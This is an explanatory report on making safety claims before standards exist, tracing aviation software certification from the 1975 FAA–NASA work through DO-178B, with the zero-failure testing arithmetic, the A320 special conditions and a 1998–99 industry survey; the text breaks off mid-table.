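# Making safety claims before the relevant standards exist

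## Safety claims, standards, and what it means for a standard to come late

A safety claim is a statement that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Aircraft makers, carmakers and, more recently, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) make such claims to regulators, customers and the public. Assurance is the work of giving those people justified confidence in a claim. In established industries, much of that work consists of following a standard, a document in which a committee sets out what developers should do or achieve.

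New technology often reaches the public before the relevant safety standards are ready. Manufacturers had to claim that computerized flight controls, and later computerized brakes and steering, were safe while committees were still working out how to judge them.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) argues that all safety certification comes down to examining an argument that evidence about a system justifies certain claims. Take an electronic brake, in which a computer carries the driver's command from the pedal to the wheels. The claim might be that the car will stop when the driver presses the pedal, at any speed and in any weather for which the maker sells it, with an acceptably small chance of failure. The evidence might include bench tests, records of code reviews and an analysis of the power supply. None of these establishes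 the claim alone. The argument connecting them to the claim might be that the car has two braking circuits, either one can stop it, and the tests show that each rarely fails, so the driver will almost never lose both.

A critic can accept every test result and still reject that argument. If both circuits run the same program, one bug can disable both. The second circuit may also introduce a new hazard, such as braking unprompted on a motorway. Rushby gives the example of an automatic fire-suppression system in a cargo hold, which deals with one hazard but introduces others.

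A safety case is a written, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment. The usual definition adds that the argument must be compelling and valid. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), omits those adjectives because a document can be a safety case even if its argument is bad. Rushby notes that after a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

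### The arithmetic of rare failures

A safety claim about the brake needs an argument as well as tests, because when failures must be very rare, nobody can test for long enough to show that they are.

Suppose that failures occur independently, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is no higher than λ has to run the system without a failure until that chance has dropped to 1 − C. Solving for T gives the exposure needed:

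T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, the numerator is −ln(0.05), or about 3. The test therefore has to last about three times the average interval between the failures the developer hopes to rule out.

US aviation guidance puts the tolerable rate for a catastrophic failure condition, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby retraces one origin of that number. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, and none of these should ever happen in the life of the fleet, each condition gets a budget of about one in a billion hours. Feeding the guidance's three rates into the formula, for the same fleet, gives this:

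| Rate to rule out, per hour | Term in the guidance | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time for the fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | Remote | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | Extremely remote | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Extremely improbable | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

The airlines will have scrapped the fleet after 33 years. Even if it had no such failure in that time, its record would support only a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 300 times the target.

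Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the software doesn't change during the test and that test conditions match those in service. Simulated hours count only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the causes of failure. A single failure during the test raises the required test time from about 3/λ to about 4.7/λ.

The method works well for modest targets. Rushby reports that nuclear regulators typically want protection software to fail less than once in a thousand demands, and that they rely on extensive random testing to show it. The same arithmetic, applied to demands instead of hours, requires about 3,000 demands without a failure, which a laboratory can manage. For stricter targets, developers have to rely on arguments about the design and the care taken in building the software.

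### A standard as an argument that nobody wrote down

Working out such an argument from scratch for every product takes a lot of work, and a lone developer may get it wrong. A committee can do the work once for a whole class of products, so Rushby treats a standard as a generic safety case. The committee debates what could go wrong and what would give confidence, then publishes a list of the evidence that developers must produce. Rushby writes that some argument presumably guides the debate, but that the committee generally doesn't state it explicitly or record it.

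Holloway and Graydon tested a similar idea when they tried to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C, the current guideline for aircraft software. They could find no reason for some of the objectives in the text or its supporting documents. Committee members had once tried to write a full rationale. They broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on why, and even less on why particular objectives applied at particular levels of criticality. Rushby's picture may therefore assume a little too much, since there may never have been one shared argument to record.

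The omission matters most when technology changes. A firm that wants to replace a required test with a mathematical proof has to show that the proof serves the test's purpose, and if nobody wrote that purpose down, the firm and the regulator have to guess at it. A standard can also demand too much in some areas and too little in others for a particular system. Rushby warns that without a written argument, the areas where it demands too little can go unnoticed, because the developer only has to produce the evidence the standard lists.

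He acknowledges that standards record the experience of a whole industry and set a minimum for its weakest members. He adds that the people and skills that develop around standards may provide more support than a safety case can on its own.

### Binding rules and voluntary standards

Complying with a standard may or may not satisfy the law. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022) quotes the World Trade Organization's definition of a standard as a document from a recognised body "with which compliance is not mandatory". If compliance is mandatory, the document is a technical regulation.

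Aviation shows the layers most clearly. A law gives an agency its powers, and the agency issues binding regulations. One FAA regulation requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable" but does not define the phrase. FAA guidance explains it and provides the figure of 10⁻⁹ as an aid to engineering judgement. For each new aircraft type, the FAA decides which regulations apply and adds special conditions for design features its existing rules do not cover. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, which is a way of showing that the aircraft meets those requirements. The FAA can accept this method without making it mandatory. A voluntary standard can serve as a means of compliance. For software, the FAA accepted DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, and said that it was not the only acceptable means.

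*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), written for the US road safety regulator, describes a different pattern for American cars. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are regulations, despite being called standards. Each generally specifies a test and a level of performance, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against it. The voluntary standards for car electronics mostly cover the development process and include no comparable pass-or-fail test.

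Standards also differ in how much they leave to the developer. A prescriptive standard requires the maker of the electronic brake to use named methods, such as a particular kind of failure analysis. An objective-based standard sets what the maker must achieve at each step, such as showing that the code meets its requirements, but leaves the method open. Under a goal-based standard, the maker argues that the brake as a whole is acceptably safe, and the standard provides criteria for judging the argument. UL 4600, written for driverless vehicles, is a goal-based standard.

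The line between prescriptive and objective-based standards is blurry. Rushby calls DO-178B a quintessential objective-based document, while *Moving Towards Goal-Based Safety Management* lists it as prescriptive. Van Eikema Hommes classifies its successor as "process prescription" but adds that it leaves the choice of method open. Such standards are hard to classify partly because a rule can fix the steps and still leave the methods open. A US National Academies study of regulation in high-hazard industries separates two questions that these labels combine: whether a rule requires a means or an end, and whether it concerns single components or the larger problem.

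Leaving the choice of methods open suits novel technology, as Van Eikema Hommes observes, but the safety achieved may vary with the skill of whoever applies the standard. Lists of methods help less experienced people but need constant updating. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, member states should, where appropriate, frame technical regulations in terms of performance rather than design. Evidence on which approach produces safer systems is scarce. In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) asked whether there was an empirical basis for preferring goals to prescription and reached no definitive conclusion. Pure versions of either approach are rare, according to *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a report on a British government site, which notes that regulators add exceptions to rules and non-binding guidelines to goals.

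For a young technology, the choice between prescribing methods and asking for a safety argument also affects how soon a committee can write the standard. The committee cannot sensibly prescribe methods until it knows which ones work, but it can ask for an argument much earlier if someone competent is available to judge it.

### Provisional documents

Committees that are not ready to publish a full standard can publish a lesser document. The best-known family of these documents comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which shares its procedures with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current rules, in the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), took effect on 5 October 2026, and earlier documents came out under earlier editions.

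A publicly available specification meets an urgent market need and often precedes a full standard. A technical specification is used for a subject still under development, or for a draft that failed its final vote as a full standard. ISO explains that committees issue technical specifications for immediate use and to collect feedback. Both kinds of specification may contain requirements, but a technical report may only convey information, such as survey results or the state of the art. In the votes below, "participating members" are the national standards bodies that take an active part in the committee, and abstentions do not count.

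| Document | Agreement needed to publish | How long it may stand |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of votes by participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Up to 5 years at first, then renewable for up to 12 years at a time, without limit |
| Technical specification | Two-thirds of participating members voting | The same |
| Publicly available specification | Simple majority of participating members voting | 6 years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
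| Technical report | Simple majority of participating members voting | The same as an International Standard |

The renewal periods are part of a new system of review dates, which ISO (2026) scheduled for May 2027 in a circular to its committees. The circular also announced that projects must reach approval within 36 months, with one extension of up to a year for full standards, or ISO will cancel them.

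Someone reading a safety claim should therefore ask what kind of document it relies on. A publicly available specification can carry the ISO name with the approval of only a bare majority, and the Directives allow competing specifications on the same subject. Such a specification may still be excellent, but a vote by national bodies is not evidence that its methods work.

### Too early and too late

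A developer who says that "the standards are not there yet" could be in different situations. There may be no standard at all, so the developer has to choose the criteria for safety, meet them, and persuade others that they are right. Or there may be a draft or interim standard, which its issuers put out for use while they write the full version and expect to revise or replace. The developer can borrow its structure, but a claim to follow it means little without the date of the version, since the next one may differ.

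In the remaining case, a standard exists but does not fit the technology. This case is easy to miss because the developer can truthfully claim compliance. Van Eikema Hommes found an example in ISO 26262, the main standard for car electronics. Its first edition defined a hazard as the result of a malfunction, which may leave out accidents where every part works as intended but systems interact unsafely. A brake could therefore meet the standard in full and still interact dangerously with other systems.

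Pressure to fill a gap quickly creates a risk of premature codification, which means fixing methods or thresholds in a standard before there is evidence that they work or before the technology has settled. Suppose a committee requires a certain analysis of every brake computer because its members expect the analysis to catch software faults, though nobody has measured whether it does. Manufacturers will pay for the analysis and auditors will check for it. Anyone with a better method will then have to show that it is equivalent to a procedure of unknown value, and changing the standard may take another three years.

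Ageing standards are a separate problem from premature ones, though the symptoms look alike. *Moving Towards Goal-Based Safety Management* argues that prescriptive standards capture the good practice of their day, soon fall behind, and may end up keeping developers from current good practice. A method codified too early, by contrast, may never have been right.

The opposite mistake is to wait until practice is entrenched. By then the brake makers have sold their designs, bought their tools and trained their staff, and regulators have approved products and would find it awkward to reverse those decisions. The engineers who know enough to write the standard mostly work for those firms. Although the committee now has far more experience to draw on, it has much less freedom to act on it and will be tempted to write down whatever its members already do.

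A committee can't just wait for the right moment to write a standard, because existing designs become more entrenched as the evidence accumulates. The problem is worse for rare failures. Under the zero-failure formula, only a large fleet in service can accumulate the hours needed to show that a design is safe enough, and by then the design is entrenched. Committees can partly avoid this problem by publishing provisional documents. A committee must convert a publicly available specification within six years or let it lapse, but it can keep confirming a technical specification indefinitely.

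## Digital flight controls and the first software guidance, 1975–1988

On a conventional airliner, a mechanical linkage carries the pilot's commands to the actuators that move the control surfaces, while on a fly-by-wire airliner a computer reads the commands and sends the actuators electrical signals. By the mid-1970s engineers could see that digital computers would soon take over this job, but there was no agreed way to judge their software.

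The FAA and NASA began planning a joint programme on the problem in the summer of 1975, as Hitt, Webb and colleagues recount in *Validation of Digital Systems in Avionics and Flight Control Applications* (1983), a handbook for FAA certification engineers and manufacturers. In April 1976 the two agencies held a workshop with industry, where the FAA said it wanted to avoid certification delays, excessive costs and any harm to safety. That December the FAA started a research programme on simulation, fault tolerance, methods of assessing reliability, and the effects of lightning. All four were still its top research priorities when the handbook came out in July 1983, seven months before Airbus applied for approval of the A320.

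### What the 1983 handbook left open

Hitt and colleagues wrote that no single method could assure flight-critical systems, then or in the future, and presented theirs as one representative method. Their chapter on open issues draws heavily on the minutes of the committee that wrote DO-178, the first guideline for aircraft software. The chapter gives several competing definitions even of the basic terms "verification" and "validation". In one of them, verification tests whether a product meets its specification, and validation tests whether the specification was right. A NASA working group had compared measuring assurance to measuring a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had yet proved, and concluded that expert judgement was what mattered in the end.

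More practical questions included whether regulators should examine software during development or only the finished product, and who would check the changes airlines intended to make after certification. Some units ran both critical and minor functions. Most committee members rejected a proposal to treat each of these units as entirely critical. They wanted programmers to keep the functions separate so that changing a minor one would not reopen the certification of the rest. The committee also rejected a standard programming language because it would have restricted designers.

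The handbook based its account of current practice mostly on NASA's F-8, a fighter converted to digital fly-by-wire. The F-8 team estimated each component's failure rate, had a second engineer review every circuit, and traced the effects of single and paired failures through the system. It did 98% of its software verification on an "iron bird", a ground rig built from the aircraft's real equipment. This approach depended heavily on how accurately ground rigs and simulators reproduced the real aircraft. An FAA speaker quoted in the handbook complained that the agency was asked daily to accept simulations that had not been sufficiently validated.

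The team found no single failure that would bring the aircraft down, but it warned that nobody could check the software with complete confidence for generic faults, which are design mistakes present in every copy of a program. The team knew of no way to show that such faults were absent to the level that flight controls required. It added that nobody could ever confirm such a method from experience, because the aim was to make even one failure unlikely over a fleet's whole life.

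The handbook's recommended procedures spread validation over the life of a system, from definition through design and integration to maintenance. An applicant's plan had to cover topics including failure analysis, fault insertion and control of software versions. The procedures helped applicants organize their evidence but did not solve the F-8 team's problem.

### A number for "extremely improbable"

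The legal requirement was older than the computers and did not mention software. Most FAA airworthiness rules dealt with one subsystem at a time, which Hitt and colleagues blamed for the varying interpretations of the requirements for digital systems. Rule 25.1309 was broader, covering an aircraft's systems both separately and in relation to one another. It required catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", and those that would injure the occupants or reduce the crew's ability to cope to be "improbable".

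Manufacturers had to show this by analysis, with tests where necessary. The analysis had to consider multiple failures, undetected failures, the stage of flight and the warnings the crew would get.

By 1983 engineers usually took "extremely improbable" to mean a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby retraces a fleet calculation that applies this limit to each of 100 failure conditions. The limit is looser than the phrase suggests, because if all 100 conditions were exactly at it, the expected number of catastrophes in the fleet's lifetime would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

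Rushby also derives the figure from accident records. The generation of aircraft before software became widespread had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. That makes 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures, or 10⁻⁹ for each of 100 conditions. This is the better argument because it starts from measured accident rates and requires only that new aircraft be no worse. But both derivations rely on the same rough guess of 100 conditions. An aircraft with 1,000 conditions could meet the limit on every one and still be ten times as dangerous as intended.

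The numerical limits also differed. Hitt and colleagues list a British limit of one fatal accident in 10 million landings and a US Air Force limit, for large aircraft, of one loss from flight-control failures in 2 million flights. They describe the right value as controversial.

For hardware, designers could see how to reach 10⁻⁹ through redundancy. Suppose each flight computer fails at random once in 10,000 hours, and the aircraft needs three working computers. With four on board, losing any two in the same hour is fatal. There are six possible pairs, so the probability is about 6 × (10⁻⁴)², or 6 × 10⁻⁸. With five on board, three have to fail, and the probability drops to about 10 × (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹¹. An industry study cited in the handbook therefore called for at least five computers, and described 10,000 hours between failures as optimistic.

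Two experimental computers built under NASA contracts were reported to have failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, but those calculations left out the sensors and actuators. Calculated failure probabilities for complete systems were much higher. In one set of analyses, the chance of losing a basic control function during a two-hour flight was about 10⁻⁵, even for the best of the three-channel designs.

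Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the computers fail independently, and a bug in a program they share breaks that assumption. The handbook reports that reliability models in use at the time covered only operating faults in hardware. Models of software reliability existed, but nobody had shown that they could predict very low failure rates.

### Why testing could not fill the gap

The zero-failure formula requires about 3 billion failure-free hours of testing to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether any statistical method could avoid this. They used a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, on average, before failing. Observing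 a single failure would therefore take more than a million years with one test specimen, or 114 years with 10,000.

One possible shortcut is to measure how a program's reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing bugs had cut one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. They fitted a trend and assumed it would hold until the program reached the target. On that assumption, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

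The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. With three versions, the system gives a wrong answer only if at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, the probability of a system failure is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second. If the failures are not independent, the probability could be as high as 10⁻² per hour.

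Programmers working separately may well make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Such an experiment can expose dependence between fairly unreliable programs, but it cannot show that very reliable ones fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who took that as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low.

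Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They wrote that a numerical requirement calls for a rigorous demonstration that the system meets it, and that such demonstrations were usually missing for software in the most critical roles. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, was still asking what regulators should make of expensive analyses that find the probability of an accident to be as tiny as required, but often turn out to be wrong.

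Nobody could measure whether flight software met the numerical target, but this does not show that the software was unsafe. In practice, the industry treated physical faults and design errors separately. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, explains that the manufacturer calculates a probability for physical faults and deals with design errors, including software errors, by following a strict development process. The safety claim for the software therefore depended on the guideline that described the process.

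### DO-178 and DO-178A

RTCA, an American non-profit that advises the FAA, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, wrote that guideline. Both set up volunteer groups on aircraft software in 1980, and RTCA published the result as DO-178 in January 1982. Among this report's sources, *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), a set of slides by a Boeing engineer, gives the fullest account of how DO-178 was received.

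According to Elliott, DO-178 was a collection of best practices that gave manufacturers and authorities a basis for discussion. It sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential tiers. Applicants were supposed to meet its intent, but it did not explain how and set no specific objectives. It also did not cover the software development process or make clear which documents the authorities needed to see.

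According to Hitt and colleagues, equipment makers were already saying that they would refuse to release some of the documents DO-178 suggested, even if customers asked for them.

DO-178 was loose, but it was probably as specific as the committee could honestly make it in 1982. Its members had only just argued about which functions were critical and when regulators should get involved. The guideline connected software checking to the aviation regulations, which Elliott counts as an achievement. But a manufacturer that claimed to have followed it told the regulator very little, because it had no objectives against which anyone could check the claim.

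The industry quickly agreed that DO-178 needed revision. A new committee started in 1983 and finished DO-178A in 1985, and EUROCAE published the same technical content. Elliott describes the new version as quite different, with rigorous requirements for the software process and its documentation.

Many companies were putting software into aircraft equipment for the first time and did not understand how to satisfy DO-178A. Elliott reports that entire projects failed because applicants and certification authorities misunderstood each other, and that the authorities differed widely from region to region, which suggests that a company could satisfy one office and be rejected by another.

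This is one engineer's summary from 26 years later, with no count and no named example of a failed project. It is still plausible, because the handbook had described differing interpretations of the airworthiness rules two years before DO-178A appeared. If Elliott is right, stricter requirements alone did not get applicants and regulators to agree on what evidence was sufficient.

### The A320 and its special conditions

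On 7 February 1984, Airbus applied to the French authority and the FAA for certification of the A320. DO-178 was then two years old, and the committee was already rewriting it. The A320 was designed to carry up to 179 passengers, with computers between the pilots' sidesticks and nearly all the control surfaces. Only the rudder and tailplane trim kept mechanical controls.

Traverse and colleagues explain how the designers guarded against computer faults. Each flight-control computer has two channels with different software. One commands the control surfaces and the other monitors it, and if their results diverge significantly, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The aircraft also carries two types of computer built to different specifications, one that runs the elaborate functions and one that is simpler. These differences go further than in the Knight and Leveson experiment,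 where every team programmed the same task, so shared mistakes should be less likely, though nobody could say by how much.

The FAA's rules for large airliners did not cover much of this design, so the agency wrote special conditions meant to give the same level of safety as those rules. In *The Certification Challenge of the High Technology Aircraft of the 1990's*, Holt (1987) counted about 25 special conditions for the A320 and expected them to become the baseline for later fly-by-wire aircraft.

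The FAA's special conditions for the A320 came late in the project. The FAA published its proposals in October 1987, more than three and a half years after the application. It had compared the French requirements, which included French special conditions, with its own and added what it thought was missing. France, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands jointly certified the A320 in February 1988, and it entered service soon afterwards, before the FAA had answered public comments. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1988) took effect on 15 December, the day scheduled for US certification.

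The FAA chose carefully which numbers to fix in its special conditions for the A320. Radio transmitters can disturb flight computers, and one commenter thought nobody could define the threat precisely and proposed testing engine electronics at 100 volts per metre until formal standards arrived. The FAA insisted on 200, citing a study of electromagnetic threats and the close integration of the A320's electronics. It set no values for gusts or severe turbulence, and told Airbus to propose and justify its own. It also left out the detailed method for rating how the aircraft handled after a failure, because it wanted some latitude the first time it used the method systematically on an airliner.

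### The request for a mechanical backup

One commenter worried that the fly-by-wire controls had no backup and asked the FAA to require an independent mechanical one. The FAA refused. It rejected the claims that experience with fly-by-wire was lacking and that fly-by-wire could not be as reliable as mechanical controls. It said fly-by-wire was working successfully in military aircraft, on the space shuttle, and on commercial aeroplanes and helicopters for secondary controls such as flaps, slats, spoilers and brakes. It added that the A320's mechanical rudder and tailplane trim worked independently of the computers.

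This was weak evidence of reliability. The FAA's answer gave no flight hours or failure counts for any of these fleets, so a reader could not work out what failure rate they supported. The shuttle had flown fewer than thirty missions. The fleets also had different standards for success. The Air Force limits listed in the 1983 handbook allowed smaller aircraft and fighters one loss in 100,000 flights from flight-control failures, which no airline would accept.

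The experience with secondary controls was closer to the A320 but covered only part of the risk. Flaps or spoilers that move when they should not can be catastrophic, so years of service without such an event gave some evidence about whether computers send dangerous commands. But Traverse and colleagues explain that if the computers on the earlier Airbus A310 stopped, the crew lost some functions and had to work harder. The A320's system had to remain available under all circumstances, and experience with flaps and spoilers could not show that it would. Concorde was the best civil precedent for electrical control of every surface, but its system was analogue and had a mechanical backup on all three axes, which is roughly what the commenter wanted.

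The FAA's point about the rudder and trim was stronger because it concerned the design of this aircraft and because a software fault could not disable those controls. But the FAA said only that they could maintain flight "for a period of time" after a short interruption of the electronic controls, while Rule 25.1309 concerns continued safe flight and landing.

Elsewhere in the same document, the FAA reasoned more cautiously. Commenters objected to a reliability requirement for the A320's electronic engine controls, arguing that existing rules already covered the risk. The agency replied that those rules had proved adequate mostly on engines with hydromechanical controls, and that electronic controls did not yet have much service experience. The same objection applied to the flight controls. By then, a full mechanical backup would have meant redesigning an airliner already in service, though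 the FAA did not give that as a reason.

The FAA did ask for evidence after approval in one area, the A320's "active controls", which move surfaces automatically to reduce the loads on the structure. How strong the structure had to be therefore depended on how reliable the controls were. The FAA required monitoring in service until there was enough experience to support the reliability estimate. If the system proved less reliable than expected, the agency could change the maintenance schedule, the design loads or the operating limits. Two commenters thought the monitoring was unnecessary or already covered by normal procedures. The FAA answered that those procedures did not require anyone to report component failures.

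By 2006 Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours. Even if there had been no catastrophic failures, the zero-failure formula would support only a claim that the failure rate was below about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 75 times the limit for a single failure condition. The calculation would also treat several aircraft types and many software versions as one system.

On one A320 flight the air conditioning failed, and the heat disabled both of the computers that run the more elaborate functions. Traverse and colleagues trace the computers' failure to a component fitted in one batch of them, and cite the incident as a reason for carrying a second type of computer.

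## The aviation software guideline DO-178B and whether it works, 1989–2012

In 1989, when the A320 was already carrying passengers, RTCA and EUROCAE set out to replace DO-178A, which companies and certification offices had interpreted in very different ways. Their committee published DO-178B in December 1992. It kept little of the old text, and Holloway and Graydon call it a complete rewrite.

### Levels and objectives

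Under DO-178B, the work required on a piece of software depends on the worst harm the software could cause. Engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft decide how bad that harm could be, which determines the software's level, from A to E. The level sets how many of the guideline's objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. The tolerable failure rates below come from the guidance on aircraft systems, because DO-178B sets none of its own.

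| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | – | 28 | No coverage rule |
| E | None | – | 0 | No coverage rule |

At the higher levels, the developer must meet some objectives "with independence", meaning that someone other than the person who produced a piece of work must check it. The developer must also keep the work traceable, so that an inspector can go from any requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and from any piece of code back to the requirement that calls for it.

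Checking all this takes more people than the FAA has, so designated engineering representatives do much of the oversight. The FAA approves these engineers, but the manufacturers usually employ them. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest, but adds that the engineers may know their own systems better than an outside inspector could.

A company could propose another means of compliance instead of DO-178B. It could also follow DO-178B but use a different method for a single objective, if it showed that the method met the objective's intent.

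### Coverage testing, with an example

The most disputed objective applies only at level A. It requires modified condition/decision coverage, meaning that tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Take the ground spoilers, panels on the wing that rise after landing to destroy lift. Suppose they should deploy when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has either armed the spoiler lever or selected reverse thrust. This decision has three conditions, and four tests are enough:

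| Test | Wheels on ground | Lever armed | Reverse thrust | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the wheels, and they give different outcomes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for the lever, and tests 3 and 4 for reverse thrust. At level B the developer could stop after tests 1 and 2, since the decision has by then been both true and false. Testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight tests. The difference grows quickly as conditions are added. A decision with ten conditions typically needs 11 tests for this kind of coverage, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

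Developers have to write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Suppose a programmer has left in a fourth condition that raises the spoilers in a maintenance mode. No requirement mentions the mode, so no test sets it. The coverage measurement then shows that the condition is untested, and someone has to explain why it is there.

Tests that achieve full coverage can still miss a serious mistake. If the programmer misplaces a bracket, the spoilers may deploy whenever the pilot selects reverse thrust, even in the air. The four tests above would all pass and would count as full coverage of the faulty code. A test with reverse thrust selected in flight would expose the error, but the coverage rule does not require that test.

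### The survey of 1998–99

Companies complained to the FAA that software approval cost too much and took too long, and that parts of the process added little. The agency commissioned five specialists to investigate, including Knight and Leveson, who had tested 27 versions of one program. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports their findings.

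Participants at a 1998 workshop listed more than 200 concerns, which the team condensed into 14 issues. Participants at a second workshop ranked the issues, and the team chose six to pursue.

| Issue | Pursued in the survey |
|---|---|
| Certification offices interpret policy inconsistently | Yes |
| The effectiveness of some required activities is unclear | Yes |
| DO-178B deals inadequately with software's effect on system safety | Yes |
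| FAA staff know too little about software engineering | No |
| Requirements are difficult to define, with or without certification | No |
| The FAA and industry do not cooperate enough | Yes |
| DO-178B's benefits over other accepted practices are unclear | No |
| Industry staff know too little about software engineering | No |
| Too little information is available about certification | Yes |
| The system of designated representatives has weaknesses | Yes |
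| DO-178B leaves too little room for innovation | No |
| The various types of FAA approval have problems | No |
| Companies do not cooperate enough with one another | No |
| Authorities outside the United States are difficult to work with | No |

Nobody had a list of everyone who worked under DO-178B, so the team could not draw a random sample and approached companies instead. More than 70 companies registered 416 people, and 300 of them replied between December 1998 and February 1999. Of those replies, 292 were complete enough to use. The answers are opinions and recollections from people whose employers chose to take part, but they are the broadest evidence here on how DO-178B worked in practice.

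Respondents distinguished sharply between its requirements:

| Requirement | Called its cost substantial | Called it extremely or somewhat valuable | Would do the same or almost as much without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 47% | 82% | 58.5% |
| Traceability | 55% | 87% | 66% |
| Level A coverage testing | 67.5% | 47.5% | 24% |

Only people with level A experience answered the questions about coverage testing. Of these, 12% had never found an error with it that other tests had missed, 59% had rarely done so, 25% occasionally and 4% frequently. This seems a poor result for an expensive activity, but 21 of the 116 people who had found errors this way said that some were safety-related, which contradicted a common belief in the industry. Hayhurst and colleagues caution that some of the 21 may have been reporting the same discovery.

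Counting the errors found in testing may also understate the rule's value, because it misses errors that designers avoided. One respondent said that knowing they would have to meet the rule had improved the design. The team could not say whether respondents who found errors tested differently from those who found none. Thirteen respondents said they did not do the testing on the source code or the compiled code, although DO-178B requires it for the software they worked on.

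Of the 77 respondents who knew their main certification office well enough to rate it, 52 had worked with more than one office, and 39 of those had received conflicting guidance within three years. Most of the 39 said the conflicts had added major costs. Half of the 77 said the FAA had gone back on a verbal agreement, and a fifth said it had gone back on a written one. These numbers are small, and several people may have been describing the same project, but they suggest that the regional differences Elliott describes under DO-178A persisted under DO-178B.

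Hayhurst and colleagues attributed the trouble partly to the guideline's form. DO-178B sets objectives but leaves the method open, so each company proposes its own method and an official has to judge whether it is good enough. That official needs to know software engineering well, and the team concluded that the FAA had too few people who did. Setting objectives had moved some of the difficulty from the committee that wrote the guideline to the certification offices.

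The survey has much less information on innovation, one of the issues the team left aside. The team did conclude that the FAA was not keeping up with software technology and was delaying tools that might have cut costs. Respondents also tended to find the written guidance insufficient on special topics such as reused software, commercial software and alternative means of compliance. These findings don't measure how many better methods companies gave up on.

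### How correctness becomes a failure rate

The tolerable failure rate is 100 times lower at level A than at level B, but level A has only one more objective. Although the developer has to meet more of the objectives with independence, they all still concern correctness, which means that the code does what its requirements say. A program with one bug might fail every hour or once in a century, and nobody can work out which from the number of completed reviews. Rushby therefore asks how more evidence of correctness can justify a claim of fewer failures, and says the question has received little attention.

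His answer builds on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. They proposed that the real claim for such software is that it is perfect, meaning it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Perfection is a stricter test than correctness. A fuel system that pumps fuel between the tanks exactly as specified is correct, but it is imperfect if following the specification would starve an engine.

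Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an engineer can hold a degree of belief that it is, and each further review or analysis can raise that belief. Perfect software never fails, so all the risk comes from the possibility that the software is imperfect:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Regulators can therefore ask for evidence on either factor. Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect and rely on testing alone to show that it meets their target of one failure in a thousand demands. Rushby points out that if they accepted a one-in-ten chance of imperfection, based on modest assurance work, testing would only have to show less than one failure in a hundred demands. That would cut the tests from about 3,000 demands to about 300, by the zero-failure formula.

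Under DO-178B, aviation regulators give no credit for tests that measure how often software fails. In effect, they assume that imperfect software will fail, and they rely on the development process as evidence that the software is perfect.

| Case | P(imperfect) | P(failure, if imperfect) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear practice, per demand | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
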